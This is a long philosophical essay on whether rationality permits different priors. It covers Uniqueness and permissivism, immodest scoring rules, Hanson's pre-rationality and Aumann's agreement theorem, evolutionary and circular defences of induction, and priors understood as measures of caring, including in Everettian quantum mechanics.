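They have a further objection, which applies even if Kim hears from only one person, say Maya. Suppose Kim herself would have started at even odds. Why should she adopt the opinion of someone who weighs simplicity in a way she rejects? She could defer only to people who share her standards, as Schoenfield recommends. But then she would treat Maya just as she would treat someone irrational, and calling Maya rational seems to serve no purpose.

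Pettigrew replies that the principle of deference this argument requires is false. Kim's case gives some support to that reply. If Kim knows that Maya began at 1 to 9, she can infer from Maya's present odds of 1 to 3 that the file tripled them. Kim triples her own even odds and becomes 75% confident in the mixed theory. She has learned a great deal from Maya while moving toward the theory that Maya doubts. She could do this because Maya updated properly from a prior that Kim knew about. Kim couldn't have done the same with someone who reasoned carelessly, so a permissivist doesn't have to treat rational and irrational strangers alike.

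### Planning what to believe

Greco and Hedden give a second argument that would apply even to Robinson Crusoe, who has nobody to defer to. Crusoe needs to plan what to think, such as how confident to be that certain berries are poisonous if he finds them. Greco and Hedden think that judging a belief rational given some evidence is closely tied to planning to hold it if one gets that evidence. Someone who judged two conflicting beliefs rational on the same evidence would then have conflicting plans.

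A permissivist could weaken the connection and say only that Phil's plans shouldn't rule out a response he judges rational. But Phil plans to stay at 75% until new evidence comes in, which rules out 25%. Alternatively, the permissivist could say that Phil plans to be at 75% if he has his present standards, and at 25% if he has Maya's. Greco and Hedden reply that Phil would expect this plan to lose him money. Suppose he will soon be offered an even bet of $10 on which theory is true. With his present standards he would bet on the mixed theory, which he now expects to earn him $5 on average. With Maya's he would bet against it, which he now expects to lose him $5 on average. So he should want to avoid acquiring her standards.

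Schoenfield can agree with all of this, since she replies to White that Phil should refuse any pill that would give him Maya's standards. She would deny only that calling Maya rational requires him to be willing to take it. So they disagree about what calling someone rational commits a person to. Greco and Hedden allow that there may be several useful notions of rationality, including one that means defensible by a person's own standards. They claim only that the notion tied to truth, deference and planning requires Uniqueness.

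They also consider whether their arguments would prove too much, by showing that only one set of *preferences* is rational. Nobody adopts other people's taste in music just because it is reasonable. And Phil, who now prefers opera to rock, can sensibly plan to attend rock concerts if his tastes change. Greco and Hedden suggest that the difference may be that truth is the standard of correctness for everyone's beliefs, while preferences may have no such shared standard. They add that Uniqueness about preferences is less absurd than it looks if we count a person's tastes as part of her situation. Two people who enjoy chocolate more than vanilla to the same degree might then both be required to prefer chocolate.

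### The usefulness of shared standards

Dogramaci and Horowitz begin with the fact that people constantly praise and criticize each other's beliefs. They assume this practice does some good and ask what best explains that.

Making people consistent can't be the whole point of calling beliefs rational or irrational, since we also criticize conspiracy theorists whose stories are consistent down to the last detail. Making people reliable can't be the whole point either. Philosophers often discuss a clairvoyant whose hunches are always right although he has no idea why, and most people still call his beliefs irrational. Dogramaci and Horowitz think that, for such a widespread human practice, saying that rationality is valuable for its own sake should be a last resort.

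Dogramaci and Horowitz's own explanation is that criticism leads people to share a single set of reliable rules. If you and I follow the same rules, you can act as my epistemic surrogate. I can trust what you tell me without examining your evidence or checking your record, because I would have drawn the same conclusion. We can then divide the work of collecting evidence and reasoning about it. If rational people could follow different rules, we would lose some of this benefit, so they infer that Uniqueness is true.

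To learn from Maya, Kim had to know how confident Maya was before she saw the evidence. If Kim had heard only that Maya was 25% confident, she couldn't have told whether the evidence had raised Maya's confidence from 10% or lowered it from 50%, and these would have opposite implications for what Kim should think. The benefit of everyone in a community having the same prior is that nobody has this problem.

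Dogramaci and Horowitz have two replies to the objection that approximate agreement would be nearly as useful as exact agreement and much easier to bring about. They doubt it would be any easier, since a dress code that allows seven exact models of khaki trousers is no simpler to enforce than one that allows a single model. They also think high standards can be worth having even if almost nobody meets them, just as a teacher may get better papers by rarely giving an A+.

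Still, people who nearly agree gain very little by agreeing exactly. If Kim would assign 75% but adopts the opinion of someone at 74%, she expects to lose only 0.0002 on the squared-error measure. The benefits of agreement therefore give people a good reason to discourage extreme priors, but not much reason to insist that only one prior is rational.

A shared standard can be useful even if there is no fact about which standard is correct. Everyone benefits if all drivers keep to the same side of the road, but that doesn't make the left the correct side in any deeper sense. If the whole community started with Maya's prior, its members could be surrogates for one another just as well as if they all started with Phil's. Dogramaci and Horowitz say that people should promote their own standards because they regard them as the most reliable ones available, but Maya's community would say that too.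 An anti-realist could accept a Uniqueness that rested on coordination alone, because it would give people a reason to agree on one prior without making any prior mistaken apart from their agreement.

Someone could instead hold that evidence supports one response regardless of what any community finds useful. Demircioğlu (2022) points out that defending this view requires showing that only evidence determines what it is rational to believe, and he complains that defenses of Uniqueness typically argue for something else. Uniqueness is false if a person's prior, her attitude to risk or her preference for simplicity also helps determine what it is rational for her to believe, independently of her evidence.

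### Mistaken priors with no correct one

The limits that Moderate Permissivism places on rational priors are hard to defend, but none of these arguments refutes the view. It allows a prior to be mistaken even if no single prior is correct, just as a bath can be too hot even if no single temperature is correct. Suppose the rational priors in the mixed theory run from 10% to 50%. Maya and Phil are then both within the range, although their priors lead them to opposite bets, while a colleague who starts at one in a billion has made a mistake.

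A limit on priors also guarantees, as coherence alone could not, that a finite amount of evidence will bring rational people close together. Suppose new fossils turn up, and the total evidence is now a thousand times as probable on the mixed theory as on the asteroid theory. Everyone who began between 10% and 50% confident in the mixed theory, and agrees about how strongly the evidence favors it, will now be between 99.1% and 99.9% confident. The colleague who began at one in a billion will still be at about one in a million. Subjective Bayesians could only say that he would eventually agree, but a moderate permissivist can say that he is being irrational now.

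Whether Ruth or Omar is mistaken depends on how wide the range is. If it includes both 50% and 90%, neither is mistaken, even though one buys the ticket and the other refuses it. If the range has a vague edge somewhere around 90%, there may be no fact about whether Ruth is mistaken. There could still be a fact about someone who was 99.9999% sure the coin was fair before seeing a single toss.

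## Whether an agent can find its own prior mistaken

Nora thinks there is a 70% chance that something lives under the ice of Jupiter's moon Europa. Ben thinks the chance is 50%. They have the same evidence, so they differ only because they started from different priors. If they can't use the evidence or any agreed rule to work out who is mistaken, perhaps one of them could find out by examining their own prior.

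Nora might start by asking how accurate her prior is likely to be. The Brier score, which *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) lists among the standard penalties for a forecast, is (Y − q)², where q is the probability given to an event and Y is 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. (The squared-error scores used for Ruth and Phil are twice as large because they also count the error about the opposite outcome.) Nora's penalty is 0.3² = 0.09 if there is life on Europa and 0.7² = 0.49 if there isn't. Since she is 70% confident of life, she expects a penalty of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Ben's penalty is 0.25 either way. He weights Nora's two penalties equally, so he expects hers to be 0.29.

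| | Expected penalty for 70% | Expected penalty for 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Nora's calculation | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Ben's calculation | 0.29 | 0.25 |

Any two people who assign different probabilities to an event each expect their own forecast to do better than the other's. Someone whose probability is p expects a forecast of q to get a squared-error penalty of p(1 − p) + (p − q)², which is smallest when q equals p.

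David Lewis (1971) named this property in *Immodest Inductive Methods*. He calls a method for forming beliefs *immodest* if someone using it to estimate the accuracy of various methods would rate none as more accurate. Nora can still admit that she may be wrong. She even knows that someone certain of the right answer, whichever it is, will score better than she will. But she doesn't expect any particular rival to do so, so this test will never give her a reason to change her prior.

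### What immodesty is worth

Nora passes partly because her penalty is the square of the distance |Y − q|. If it were the distance itself, she would expect a penalty of 0.42 for her own 70% and only 0.30 for complete certainty that there is life. Nearly everyone who is uncertain would then have to think that they ought to be certain.

Most philosophers take this as a reason to reject the plain distance as a measure of accuracy. They prefer measures that are *strictly proper*, meaning that every coherent person expects her own degrees of belief to score better than any alternative. Pérez Carballo (2023) points out in *Generalized Immodesty Principles in Epistemic Utility Theory* that this preference can't be justified just by saying that rational people are immodest. It also needs a premise such as that a person's way of valuing accuracy shouldn't, by itself, make any coherent beliefs irrational.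 But if we choose the measure so that every coherent person passes, Nora's passing can hardly count in favor of her prior.

Even under the Brier score, Nora expects her own opinions to do best only when the rival opinions are about the same things. Pérez Carballo shows that if the penalties are simply added up, Nora would expect to do better by having no opinion about Europa, since having no opinion brings no penalty.

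Lewis thought immodesty was worth having anyway. If a consumer magazine ranks consumer magazines and puts a competitor first, anyone who trusts it should stop reading it and buy the competitor. In the same way, anyone who trusts a method that isn't immodest has a reason to abandon it, so Lewis calls immodesty a necessary condition for stable trust. It isn't sufficient, which he illustrates with a borrowed example of a fortune-teller who looked into her crystal ball to find out whether crystal gazing is reliable and saw the answer "Yes".

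He also tried using immodesty to choose λ, the number of imaginary observations in Carnap's formula. He measured accuracy, as Carnap had, by the average squared error in estimating how common each kind of thing is. Take a population of N things and an agent with no evidence about them. Lewis's equations then imply that if she uses λ, she will estimate that the most accurate value is

(N − 1)λ / (N + λ)

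For ten patients and λ = 2, this is 1.5. If she switches to 1.5, she will find that she should have chosen about 1.17, and repeating the process moves λ down toward zero. Only an agent who uses λ = 0 will be content to keep her value, and she is certain before seeing any patients that all ten will fare alike.

Under Carnap's measure of accuracy, the immodesty test selected only one prior, and it was a terrible one. Lewis thought it obviously unreasonable, but he preferred to blame the measure rather than give up immodesty. The test doesn't single out any prior with the Brier score instead of Carnap's measure.

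### Hanson's question about origins

In *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, the economist Robin Hanson (2006) proposes a different check, in which Nora would ask how she came to have her prior rather than how accurate it is. In a later post, *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, he gives the example of a person who discovers that someone has just altered her prior at random with a brain probe. She would presumably want her old prior back.

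Suppose Nora inherited a gene for optimism and Ben didn't, and this is the only reason she is at 70% and he is at 50%. By the usual rules of inheritance, Ben could just as easily have inherited the gene instead of Nora, and who got it has nothing to do with Europa. Can she know all this and stay at 70%?

The standard models of rational agents don't let her ask. They treat everyone's prior as fixed and known to all, so the probability of life on Europa *given that she had Ben's prior* is undefined. Hanson adds an imaginary earlier stage, when Nora doesn't yet know which prior anyone will get. He calls her probabilities at that stage her *pre-prior*. Write q for her pre-prior, p₁ to p_N for the priors that nature hands out to N people, and p_i for the one that she gets. Hanson's condition of *pre-rationality* is that, for any event E,

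q(E | p₁, p₂, …, p_N) = p_i(E)

In words, Nora's prior should be what she would have arrived at by starting from her pre-prior and learning who got which prior. For the two siblings, this requires:

- q(life | Nora gets 70% and Ben gets 50%) = 0.7
- q(life | Nora gets 50% and Ben gets 70%) = 0.5

At the earlier stage, Nora thinks these two assignments equally likely, so her probability of life on Europa is 0.6. By Bayes' rule, if she learned that there was life there, her probability of having the optimism gene would rise from 0.5 to 0.5 × 0.7 / 0.6, or about 0.58. To be pre-rational, she would therefore have to treat life on Europa as evidence about which sibling inherited the gene.

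She doesn't believe that, because she accepts what geneticists say about inheritance. On their account, life on Europa is equally likely under both assignments, so the two conditional probabilities must be equal and can't be 0.7 and 0.5. She has to reject the genetics, violate pre-rationality or stop letting the gene affect her opinion. Hanson thinks she should do the last.

The condition also requires Nora to treat her own prior and Ben's very differently. Hanson proves that, in a pre-rational person's pre-prior, other people's priors give no further information about anything else once her own prior is given. Nora must think that her prior would have been different only if the facts had been more likely to be different, and that Ben's prior gives information about the facts only to the extent that it varies with hers. Ben, if he is pre-rational, must think the reverse. So two pre-rational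 people with different priors must disagree about where priors come from.

This conflicts with Schoenfield's view that Phil can stay at 75% after discovering that a different university would have left him at 25%. On Hanson's view, if Phil's choice of university had nothing to do with what killed the dinosaurs, he has no basis for thinking that his standards track the truth better than Maya's.

### Agreeing to disagree

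The conclusion Hanson was trying to reach would support an assumption economists already made. Most of their models of people with different information assume that everyone has the same prior, so that all differences in belief come from differences in information. They call this the common prior assumption, or the Harsanyi doctrine, after John Harsanyi.

Suppose Nora and Ben start from the same prior and each then sees some private evidence. Suppose their current probabilities for life on Europa are also common knowledge, meaning that each knows them, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that the two probabilities must then be equal, even though neither person has seen the other's evidence.

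To see why, suppose it is common knowledge between Nora and Ben that she is at 70% and he is at 50%, and let C be everything that is common knowledge between them. C leaves open several possibilities for what Nora saw, but each must have led her to 70%, or her being at 70% wouldn't be common knowledge. So according to her prior, the probability of life given C is an average of values that are all 70%, which is 70%. By the same reasoning, the probability of life given C is 50% according to Ben's prior. A single prior can't give both answers, so Nora and Ben must have different priors.

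People often knowingly disagree, even after long discussion. If they ought to have a common prior, much of this disagreement is irrational. If they are free to have different priors, the theorem doesn't apply to them.

Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asks why economists insist on common priors when they accept that utilities are personal. In Savage's theory, each person's preferences determine both her utilities and her probabilities. Hanson gives an answer of sorts in *Rationality Requires Common Priors*. He grants that one can rescale a person's probabilities and utilities together without changing any of her decisions, but he thinks that calling an event unlikely means something different from saying that you care little about what happens if it occurs. Even if he is right, this shows only that probabilities differ from utilities, not that everyone should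 start with the same probabilities.

Faruk Gul objects to the stage at which people are supposed to have had the prior. Most people, in economic models and in life, never went through a time when they knew nothing. In *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*, a reply to a later paper of Aumann's, Gul considers two ways to understand the models. If a model is only a convenient way to represent what people believe now, including their beliefs about one another's beliefs, then the earlier stage is meaningless, and so is the claim that people shared a prior at that stage. If the stage is real, Gul says that Aumann's approach is distinctively non-Bayesian.

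One can try to avoid this by restating the assumption in terms of what people currently believe, as *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information* (Bonanno and Nehring, 1996) does for two versions of it. That would give the assumption a meaning, but it wouldn't yet give anyone a reason to satisfy it. Hanson's argument was meant to supply that reason using only the consistency of a single person's beliefs.

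### Whether anyone has a pre-prior

Gul's objection seems to apply twice to Hanson, because Hanson adds another stage before the one Gul questions. Hanson describes the beliefs at this added stage as counterfactual. They represent what Nora considers reasonable to think about how people get their priors, and nobody needs ever to have held them.

If Nora does have such beliefs, her pre-prior looks more like her real prior, and her 70% looks like the result of updating on her gene as if it were evidence about Europa. That would be an ordinary mistake of treating irrelevant information as relevant. If she has no such beliefs, her 70% has nothing to conflict with.

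*Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, a post on the dispute between Hanson and Wei Dai, discusses Dai's example of a programmer who tosses a coin to decide whether to build a robot that thinks coins land heads two thirds of the time or one that thinks they land heads one third of the time. Suppose the programmer builds the two-thirds robot, and the robot knows exactly how it was made. It isn't pre-rational, because the programmer's toss gives no evidence about other coins, but it violates no law of probability. On the next toss, it expects a Brier penalty of about 0.22 for its own forecast and 0.25 for a forecast of one half, so it has no motive to change.

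Dai complains that Hanson defines pre-rationality without explaining how an agent that lacks it should acquire it. Hanson replies that he was proposing one more constraint on rationality, and that a complete procedure for becoming rational from any starting point is too much to ask. That seems fair, but even without a complete procedure, the robot needs a reason to care about the constraint, and nothing in its probabilities gives it one. The post agrees with Hanson that something is wrong with the robot's position, but admits that the robot may be unable to escape it.

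In another of the post's examples, cosmic rays occasionally alter a robot's beliefs. A designer could give this robot a prior that allows for the possibility, so that when it finds evidence of a hit in some memory cell, it restores the old value. The robot would then be correcting something that functions as its prior, but it could do so only because the undamaged part of its beliefs already included the view that cosmic rays are a bad source of opinions. Dai's robot has no undamaged opinion about coins that it could restore.

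Even an agent with a pre-prior may have a bad one. Suppose Nora believes that a benevolent god gives the optimism gene to whichever sibling would be right to be optimistic. She thinks that her prior tracks the truth and that Ben's doesn't, so she can be pre-rational at 70%. We could give her evidence that genes don't work like that, but she would weigh it using her own views about gods and genes, and if she is dogmatic enough, she won't change her mind. People learn about genetics only during their lives, and Hanson allows for this by adding such background information to both sides of his condition. But how someone interprets that information still depends on the beliefs she brings to it.

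The condition doesn't guarantee that Nora and Ben will agree, either, because Hanson lets pre-priors vary from person to person. If Nora's pre-prior gives life on Europa 65% and Ben's gives it 55%, each could move to that number whatever their genes, and they would still disagree. If they could just as easily have had each other's pre-priors, Hanson's argument would apply again one level up, but it would need a further set of beliefs behind the pre-priors.

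The argument is still useful to people. Unlike a robot with one complete prior, Nora has opinions about Europa, genetics and which influences to trust that nobody has checked are consistent. If she accepts Mendel's rules and finds that her optimism comes from an inherited gene, she has a good reason to doubt her 70%. She found that reason using only beliefs she already had, but she can't find a mistake that all her beliefs share.

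Dai also thinks that if pre-rationality applies to probabilities, it should apply to preferences, which are equally a product of genetic luck. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* treats the two differently but has no settled explanation for this. It seems reasonable for two people to average their beliefs when they discover that those beliefs differ only because of genetic chance. But they seem to have no reason to average their tastes if they discover that a gene makes one of them love cilantro and the other hate it.

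### The evolutionary defense

Hanson's argument is about differences between people, and he allows that it may be rational for a prior to depend on attitudes that the whole species shares. Eliezer Yudkowsky says in *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* that natural selection would have quickly eliminated brains with priors as unhelpful as counterinductive ones. If he is right, there is a reason to trust those shared attitudes, because the process that gave people their shared priors was sensitive to how the world works, as Hanson wants the origin of a prior to be.

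Suppose half of a population of foragers expects a bush that fed them yesterday to feed them today, and the other half expects the opposite. If members of the first group leave twice as many surviving offspring, they outnumber the second group by 1,024 to 1 after ten generations.

Selection here works like conditionalization. A type's share of the next generation is its current share multiplied by its relative number of offspring, divided by the sum of these products for all types. Bayes' rule does the same with the probabilities of hypotheses, so the starting shares act as a prior. If only one forager in a million had begun with the useful expectation, her descendants would still make up about one in a thousand foragers after ten generations.

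In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, Wei Dai uses this parallel against the defense. He thinks we can trust the prior in our genes only to the extent that evolution approximates Bayesian updating. In that case, our prior is evolution's posterior, and we need to ask about the prior evolution started from. Dai says this earlier prior would have to represent total ignorance, which no prior seems able to do. Even the universal prior contains information about which computer someone chose.

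A defender might answer that evolution is a physical process and has no beliefs to justify. It started from whatever molecules were around, and foragers who expected food in the right places did better. This is a fair reply to the demand for total ignorance, because it explains causally how creatures came to have useful priors in a regular world.

It doesn't show that those priors will go on being useful. Ancestors who expected emeralds to stay green and ancestors who expected them to stay grue would have behaved identically before 2050, so selection couldn't have favored either. To infer that a prior that worked for our ancestors will work for us, we have to assume that the future will resemble the past in the relevant way, and the grue-minded would disagree with us about which way is relevant. We also know about evolution only because we interpreted fossils and genes with the priors we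 were trying to defend. (Selection rewards leaving offspring, moreover, and true belief only where it helps, a point that the philosopher Sharon Street has used against realism about values.)

The defense works better as a test that our priors could have failed. If biologists had found that selection usually favored creatures whose expectations were wildly wrong, we would have reason to distrust our own. Instead, they found a process that could plausibly have produced roughly reliable brains, which fits what we already believed. So our beliefs about induction and about our origins support each other, but we have no independent way to check the whole set.

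### Yudkowsky on circular justification

When someone asks Yudkowsky why he expects the future to resemble the past, he eventually answers that this expectation has worked before, and he openly accepts that this reasoning is circular. He thinks there is no alternative, because anyone who examines her standards has to use some standards to do it, and she may as well use the best ones she has. If she handed the job to a computer program, she would still be relying on her own decision to trust it.

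He denies that this makes every circular argument acceptable. Someone could write on a sheet of paper that everything on it is true and that a helium atom weighs 20 grams. The first claim supports the second, but we have no plausible explanation of how writing those words could have made them match the atom's weight. We do, however, have an explanation of how creatures with brains came to form roughly accurate expectations. In a follow-up essay, *My Kind of Reflection*, he adds that consistency is no special sign of truth, since someone could draw a map from imagination and make four copies that all agree with it. He also distinguishes *whether* induction works, which he thinks induction may help to answer, from *why* it works. He admits that he hasn't formalized the difference between his kind of loop and ordinary circular reasoning.

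The difficulty is that someone with opposite standards can also defend them with circular reasoning. Yudkowsky imagines asking creatures with counterinductive priors why they keep relying on methods that have always failed. They reply that the past failures are their reason to expect the methods to work next time.

One might hope to tell the two loops apart by asking whether each could have come out the other way. Yudkowsky says that if the future stopped resembling the past and he survived, he would have to start questioning induction. The sheet of paper never gives you any such reason to question it. But this test doesn't catch the counterinductivist:

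| | If induction has usually worked | If induction has usually failed |
|---|---|---|
| An inductivist predicts that | induction will work | induction will fail |
| A counterinductivist predicts that | induction will fail | induction will work |

Yudkowsky and the counterinductivist each approve of their own method if induction has usually worked, and each would have reason to abandon that method if induction had usually failed. Her approval was therefore just as much at risk as his. She can even accept his account of evolution and conclude that, because selection has always eliminated creatures like her, it will soon favor them.

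Sosna (2021), in *Epistemic Circularity and Non-Inferential Justification*, makes a related complaint about arguments whose premises we can justifiably believe only if their conclusions are true. If it is too easy to be justified in believing the premises, such arguments would support nearly any method equally well, so they can't show that one method is better than another.

The circularity is vicious in an argument meant to give an inductivist and a counterinductivist a shared reason to prefer induction, but it is harmless, and unavoidable, when a person is trying to improve the beliefs she has. *My Kind of Reflection* gives the example of simplicity. Most people instinctively find an angry god a simpler explanation of lightning than differential equations. Over time, people who started with that instinct learned to regard the equations as simpler in a more useful sense, by applying the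 same brains to what they saw.

A counterinductivist can examine herself as carefully as anyone else. If her beliefs are coherent and include an account of her own origins that satisfies her, she will find nothing to correct. A realist can still say that she is mistaken, and might be right, but would have to appeal to a fact that the counterinductivist cannot discover by her own standards.

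## Priors read as a measure of what an agent cares about

Perhaps the counterinductivist finds nothing to correct because a prior isn't the kind of thing that can be false. It may be more like a preference, even though it looks like a belief about which world is actual. An agent has it before she has any evidence about that, and she uses it in practice to help choose between actions.

In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, Wei Dai considers this possibility. He treats a prior as a set of weights on possible worlds (complete histories of how everything might go) and describes four things the weights could mean.

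| Which possible worlds are real | What the weight of a world measures |
|---|---|
| Only one | How confident the agent is that this is the real one |
| All of them | How confident the agent is that she is in this one |
| All of them, to different degrees | How real this one is |
| All of them | How much the agent cares about this one |

Most people assume that only one world is real. Dai objects that the choice of that world seems arbitrary, and that we would have to be very lucky to be alive, since most possible worlds are lifeless. Also, an agent who has not yet observed anything knows nothing about the process that made one world real, so she has no basis for her weights.

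If all worlds are real and the agent is wondering which one she is in, she has no reason to favor any of them before she looks. That suggests equal weights, but if there are infinitely many worlds, equal weights can't add up to 1, as in de Finetti's lottery. Some commenters on the post suggested spreading the weight evenly over a continuous range, as one can with the numbers between 0 and 1. The result depends on how one matches worlds to numbers, which is the same problem as in the cube factory.

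On the view that some worlds are more real than others, people sometimes call the weight "reality fluid". Dai's complaints about the one-world view also apply to this view. It seems arbitrary which worlds get more of the fluid, and nobody has any information about how it was distributed.

How much an agent cares about each world also seems arbitrary, but arbitrariness may be acceptable here, since people don't have to derive preferences such as a fondness for opera from a state of total ignorance. Dai leans toward this reading because arbitrariness is least troubling under it, though he admits that one could also describe it as adding another hard problem to those already grouped under "values", where it may never be solved.

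Caring about a world is different from caring about what happens in it. Someone who cares about surviving until tomorrow looks both ways before crossing the road, whereas someone who cares only about *worlds in which* she survives until tomorrow has no reason to avoid stepping in front of a bus, because she gives no weight to the worlds in which it kills her. Dai's weights measure how much an agent cares about each world. The agent multiplies them by her utilities, which measure how good things are within each world.

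### Why choices can't separate belief from care

Suppose there are two possible worlds, S and O. Ida gives S a probability of 0.9 and O a probability of 0.1, and cares equally about what happens in each. Joel gives each a probability of 0.5, but cares nine times as much about what happens in S as in O. Option X produces 1 unit of something good in S and nothing in O. Option Y produces 5 units in O and nothing in S.

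| | Value of X | Value of Y |
|---|---|---|
| Ida | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 |
| Joel | 0.5 × 9 × 1 = 4.5 | 0.5 × 1 × 5 = 2.5 |

Ida and Joel both choose X and value it 1.8 times as much as Y. Joel values every option five times as much as Ida does, so they will make the same choice from any set of options and accept the same gambles.

This works for any number of worlds. Let P(s) be an agent's probability for world s, and let U(s, a) be the utility of doing a in that world. Take any other probabilities Q that rule out the same worlds as P, and define a new utility:

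V(s, a) = P(s) × U(s, a) / Q(s)

When we multiply V by Q, the Q's cancel, so each option has the same expected value under Q and V as under P and U.

Economists call a utility *state-dependent* if the same prize can be worth different amounts in different states of the world. Savage's representation theorem derives a single set of probabilities from a person's preferences, but only by assuming that each prize is worth the same in every state. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1990) showed in *State-Dependent Utilities* that, without this assumption, the person's preferences also fit any other set of probabilities that assigns zero to the same states as the original set.

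They also pointed out that a person's preferences can't show that the assumption is true. In a simplified version of one of their examples, a dollar will buy either 100 yen or 200 yen next year. Someone likes a ticket that pays $1 in the first case exactly as much as one that pays $1 in the second. If a dollar is worth the same to her in both cases, she thinks they are equally likely. But a yen is worth a cent in the first case and half a cent in the second, so she likes a ticket that pays 1 yen in the first case twice as much as one that pays 1 yen in the second. If we assumed instead that a yen is worth the same to her in both cases, we would conclude that she thinks the first case is twice as likely as the second. Her preferences satisfy Savage's conditions whether the prizes are counted in dollars or in yen.

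New evidence doesn't lead Ida and Joel to different choices either, as long as they agree about how likely it is in each world. Suppose they observe something that had a 20% chance of happening in S and a 60% chance in O. Ida's probability for S falls from 0.9 to 0.75, and Joel's from 0.5 to 0.25. Ida now values X at 0.75 and Y at 1.25, while Joel values them at 2.25 and 3.75. Both switch to Y, and both value X 0.6 times as much as Y. Their ratios stay equal after any such evidence, because conditionalization multiplies both people's odds by the same factor and doesn't change Joel's nine-to-one concern for S.

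If someone asked which world they were in, Ida would say it was probably S, and Joel would say he had no idea. Many people will feel that this difference matters and that it has to do with what each of them *expects*.

In *Probabilities are not the right concept*, Matolcsi tries to explain expectation in terms of choices. He says that anticipating an event means spending time thinking about its consequences. That time is wasted unless the event happens, so anticipation is a kind of bet. Being surprised means ending up in a situation one didn't plan for. On this account, Joel anticipates S just as strongly as Ida does, because he cares so much more about what happens there and plans accordingly. If they turn out to be in O, both will be surprised.

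But Joel would also say that he had thought O as likely as S all along. Being unprepared for something seems different from having thought it unlikely, but Matolcsi's account treats them as the same. Matolcsi could correctly reply that the difference has no practical consequences.

### Betting with money, chocolate and planets

Matolcsi is sympathetic to defining probabilities by bets, so he tests several versions. Under the simplest version, an event has a 10% probability for you if you are indifferent between getting $1 if it doesn't happen and $9 if it does. This fails for an event like hyperinflation, because $9 would then buy almost nothing. You might choose the $1 over the $9 even if you were sure hyperinflation was more likely than not.

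He then tries a prize that keeps its value, the experience of eating a piece of chocolate. The difficulty shows up in the Sleeping Beauty puzzle. Researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails. In the tails case, a drug makes her forget the first waking. When she wakes, how likely should she think it is that the coin landed heads?

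Suppose that each time she wakes, she can choose between two offers: chocolate if the coin landed heads, or chocolate if a newly drawn random number between 0 and 1 is below p. Her probability of heads is the value of p at which she is indifferent between the two offers.

If two forgotten chocolates are exactly twice as good as one, only the average number she eats matters. Betting on heads gives her an average of 1/2. Betting on the random number gives her an average of p if the coin lands heads and 2p if it lands tails, or 3p/2 overall. The two bets give the same average when p is 1/3.

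If eating the same chocolate again after forgetting it adds nothing, what matters is the chance of eating at least one. This is 1/2 if she bets on heads. If she bets on the random number, it is p on heads and 1 − (1 − p)² on tails, so the two offers are equally good when

½p + ½(1 − (1 − p)²) = ½

which gives a p of about 0.382. Matolcsi thinks the second chocolate is worth something, though less than the first, so his own answer lies between the two. Beauty's "probability" that a coin landed heads therefore depends on a question in ethics, about the value of repeating an experience one has forgotten.

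Matolcsi's third prize is a happy planet that appears too far away for anything on Earth to affect it. This prize avoids the hyperinflation problem and gives a probability of 1/3 in the Sleeping Beauty problem. It fails when the question is whether we live in a simulation, because one has to decide whether the planet appears inside or outside the simulation. It may also fail when the question is how many alien civilizations there are, since an extra happy planet might matter less in a universe already full of them. Matolcsi keeps this definition for everyday questions, such as whether it will rain. For the stranger questions, he refuses to give a probability and asks what decision depends on the answer.

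No prize can have the same value in every state for someone like Joel, who cares more about everything that happens in S. Savage's theorem requires such a prize, and each new prize is an attempt to find one. With happy planets as the prize, Joel would bet on being in S at odds of 9 to 1, and we would infer from the test that he is 90% confident of being in S.

### Caring about future branches

Some physicists and philosophers have a more concrete reason to replace probability with care. On the Everett, or many-worlds, interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible result of a measurement occurs, each in its own branch of the universe. An experimenter about to measure whether an atom's spin is up or down knows that one of her successors will see "up" and another will see "down". Yet physicists use the Born rule to give each result a probability by squaring the size of a number called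 its amplitude. It is hard to see what a 90% probability of "up" could mean if both results are certain to occur.

Greaves (2003), in *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse*, proposes that the weight the Born rule gives an outcome measures how much the experimenter should care about the successor who sees it. If the rule gives "up" 90%, she should give nine times as much weight to the interests of the successor who sees "up" as to those of the one who sees "down". She can then calculate expected utilities in the usual way, even though she isn't uncertain about anything. Greaves rejects the suggestion that the experimenter should wonder which successor she will become, because there is no further fact about that once the physics is settled. Greaves considers it only a question about words whether the weights should be called "probabilities".

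The experimenter also needs a reason to believe quantum mechanics. Her evidence for it is experimental results, and if every result occurs in some branch, it isn't obvious how seeing one of them could support the theory. Greaves answers with a version of the Dutch book argument for conditionalization. Before a measurement, a bookmaker offers the experimenter a bet on the result at the price her caring measure makes fair. Afterwards he offers her two more bets at prices that reflect her new opinions. If she has changed her confidence in a theory other than by conditionalizing, he can choose the bets so that she loses money in *every* branch. Greaves thinks this is as bad as losing money however things turn out. Greaves admits that the argument doesn't work against someone who treats the result as irrelevant and doesn't change her confidence at all.

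David Deutsch and David Wallace tried to prove that a rational agent must use the Born weights. Their theorem would answer the complaint that caring measures are arbitrary, since it would leave the agent no choice of measure. It relies on an axiom, which Wallace calls Measurement Neutrality, that an agent shouldn't care how a device carries out a given measurement as long as the atom's state and the payoffs are the same. Greaves thinks this axiom loses much of its appeal once we stop treating the agent as uncertain about the result. She concludes that we should accept the Born weights as a basic principle of rational action.

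In *Probability in the Everett World*, Huw Price asks what would make that principle correct. He imagines a Heretic who agrees with everyone else about an atom's state but applies a mathematical operation to it before using the Born rule. When the usual weights for "up" and "down" are 1/2 each, hers are 1/3 and 2/3, so she would rather play a game that pays on "down" than one that pays on "up".

Wallace has an argument against agents like the Heretic. Suppose that after either game someone erases the record of whether the result was "up" or "down", but leaves the winner with the prize. Both games then end with the universe in the same state, so an agent who cares only about the prize should be indifferent between them. Price replies that the Heretic still gives twice as much weight to winning by "down", and the erasure gives her no reason to stop. He also thinks that if only the total state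 mattered, as the principle behind Wallace's argument implies, she would have to be indifferent between winning and losing, because the branch where she wins and the branch where she loses belong to the same total state.

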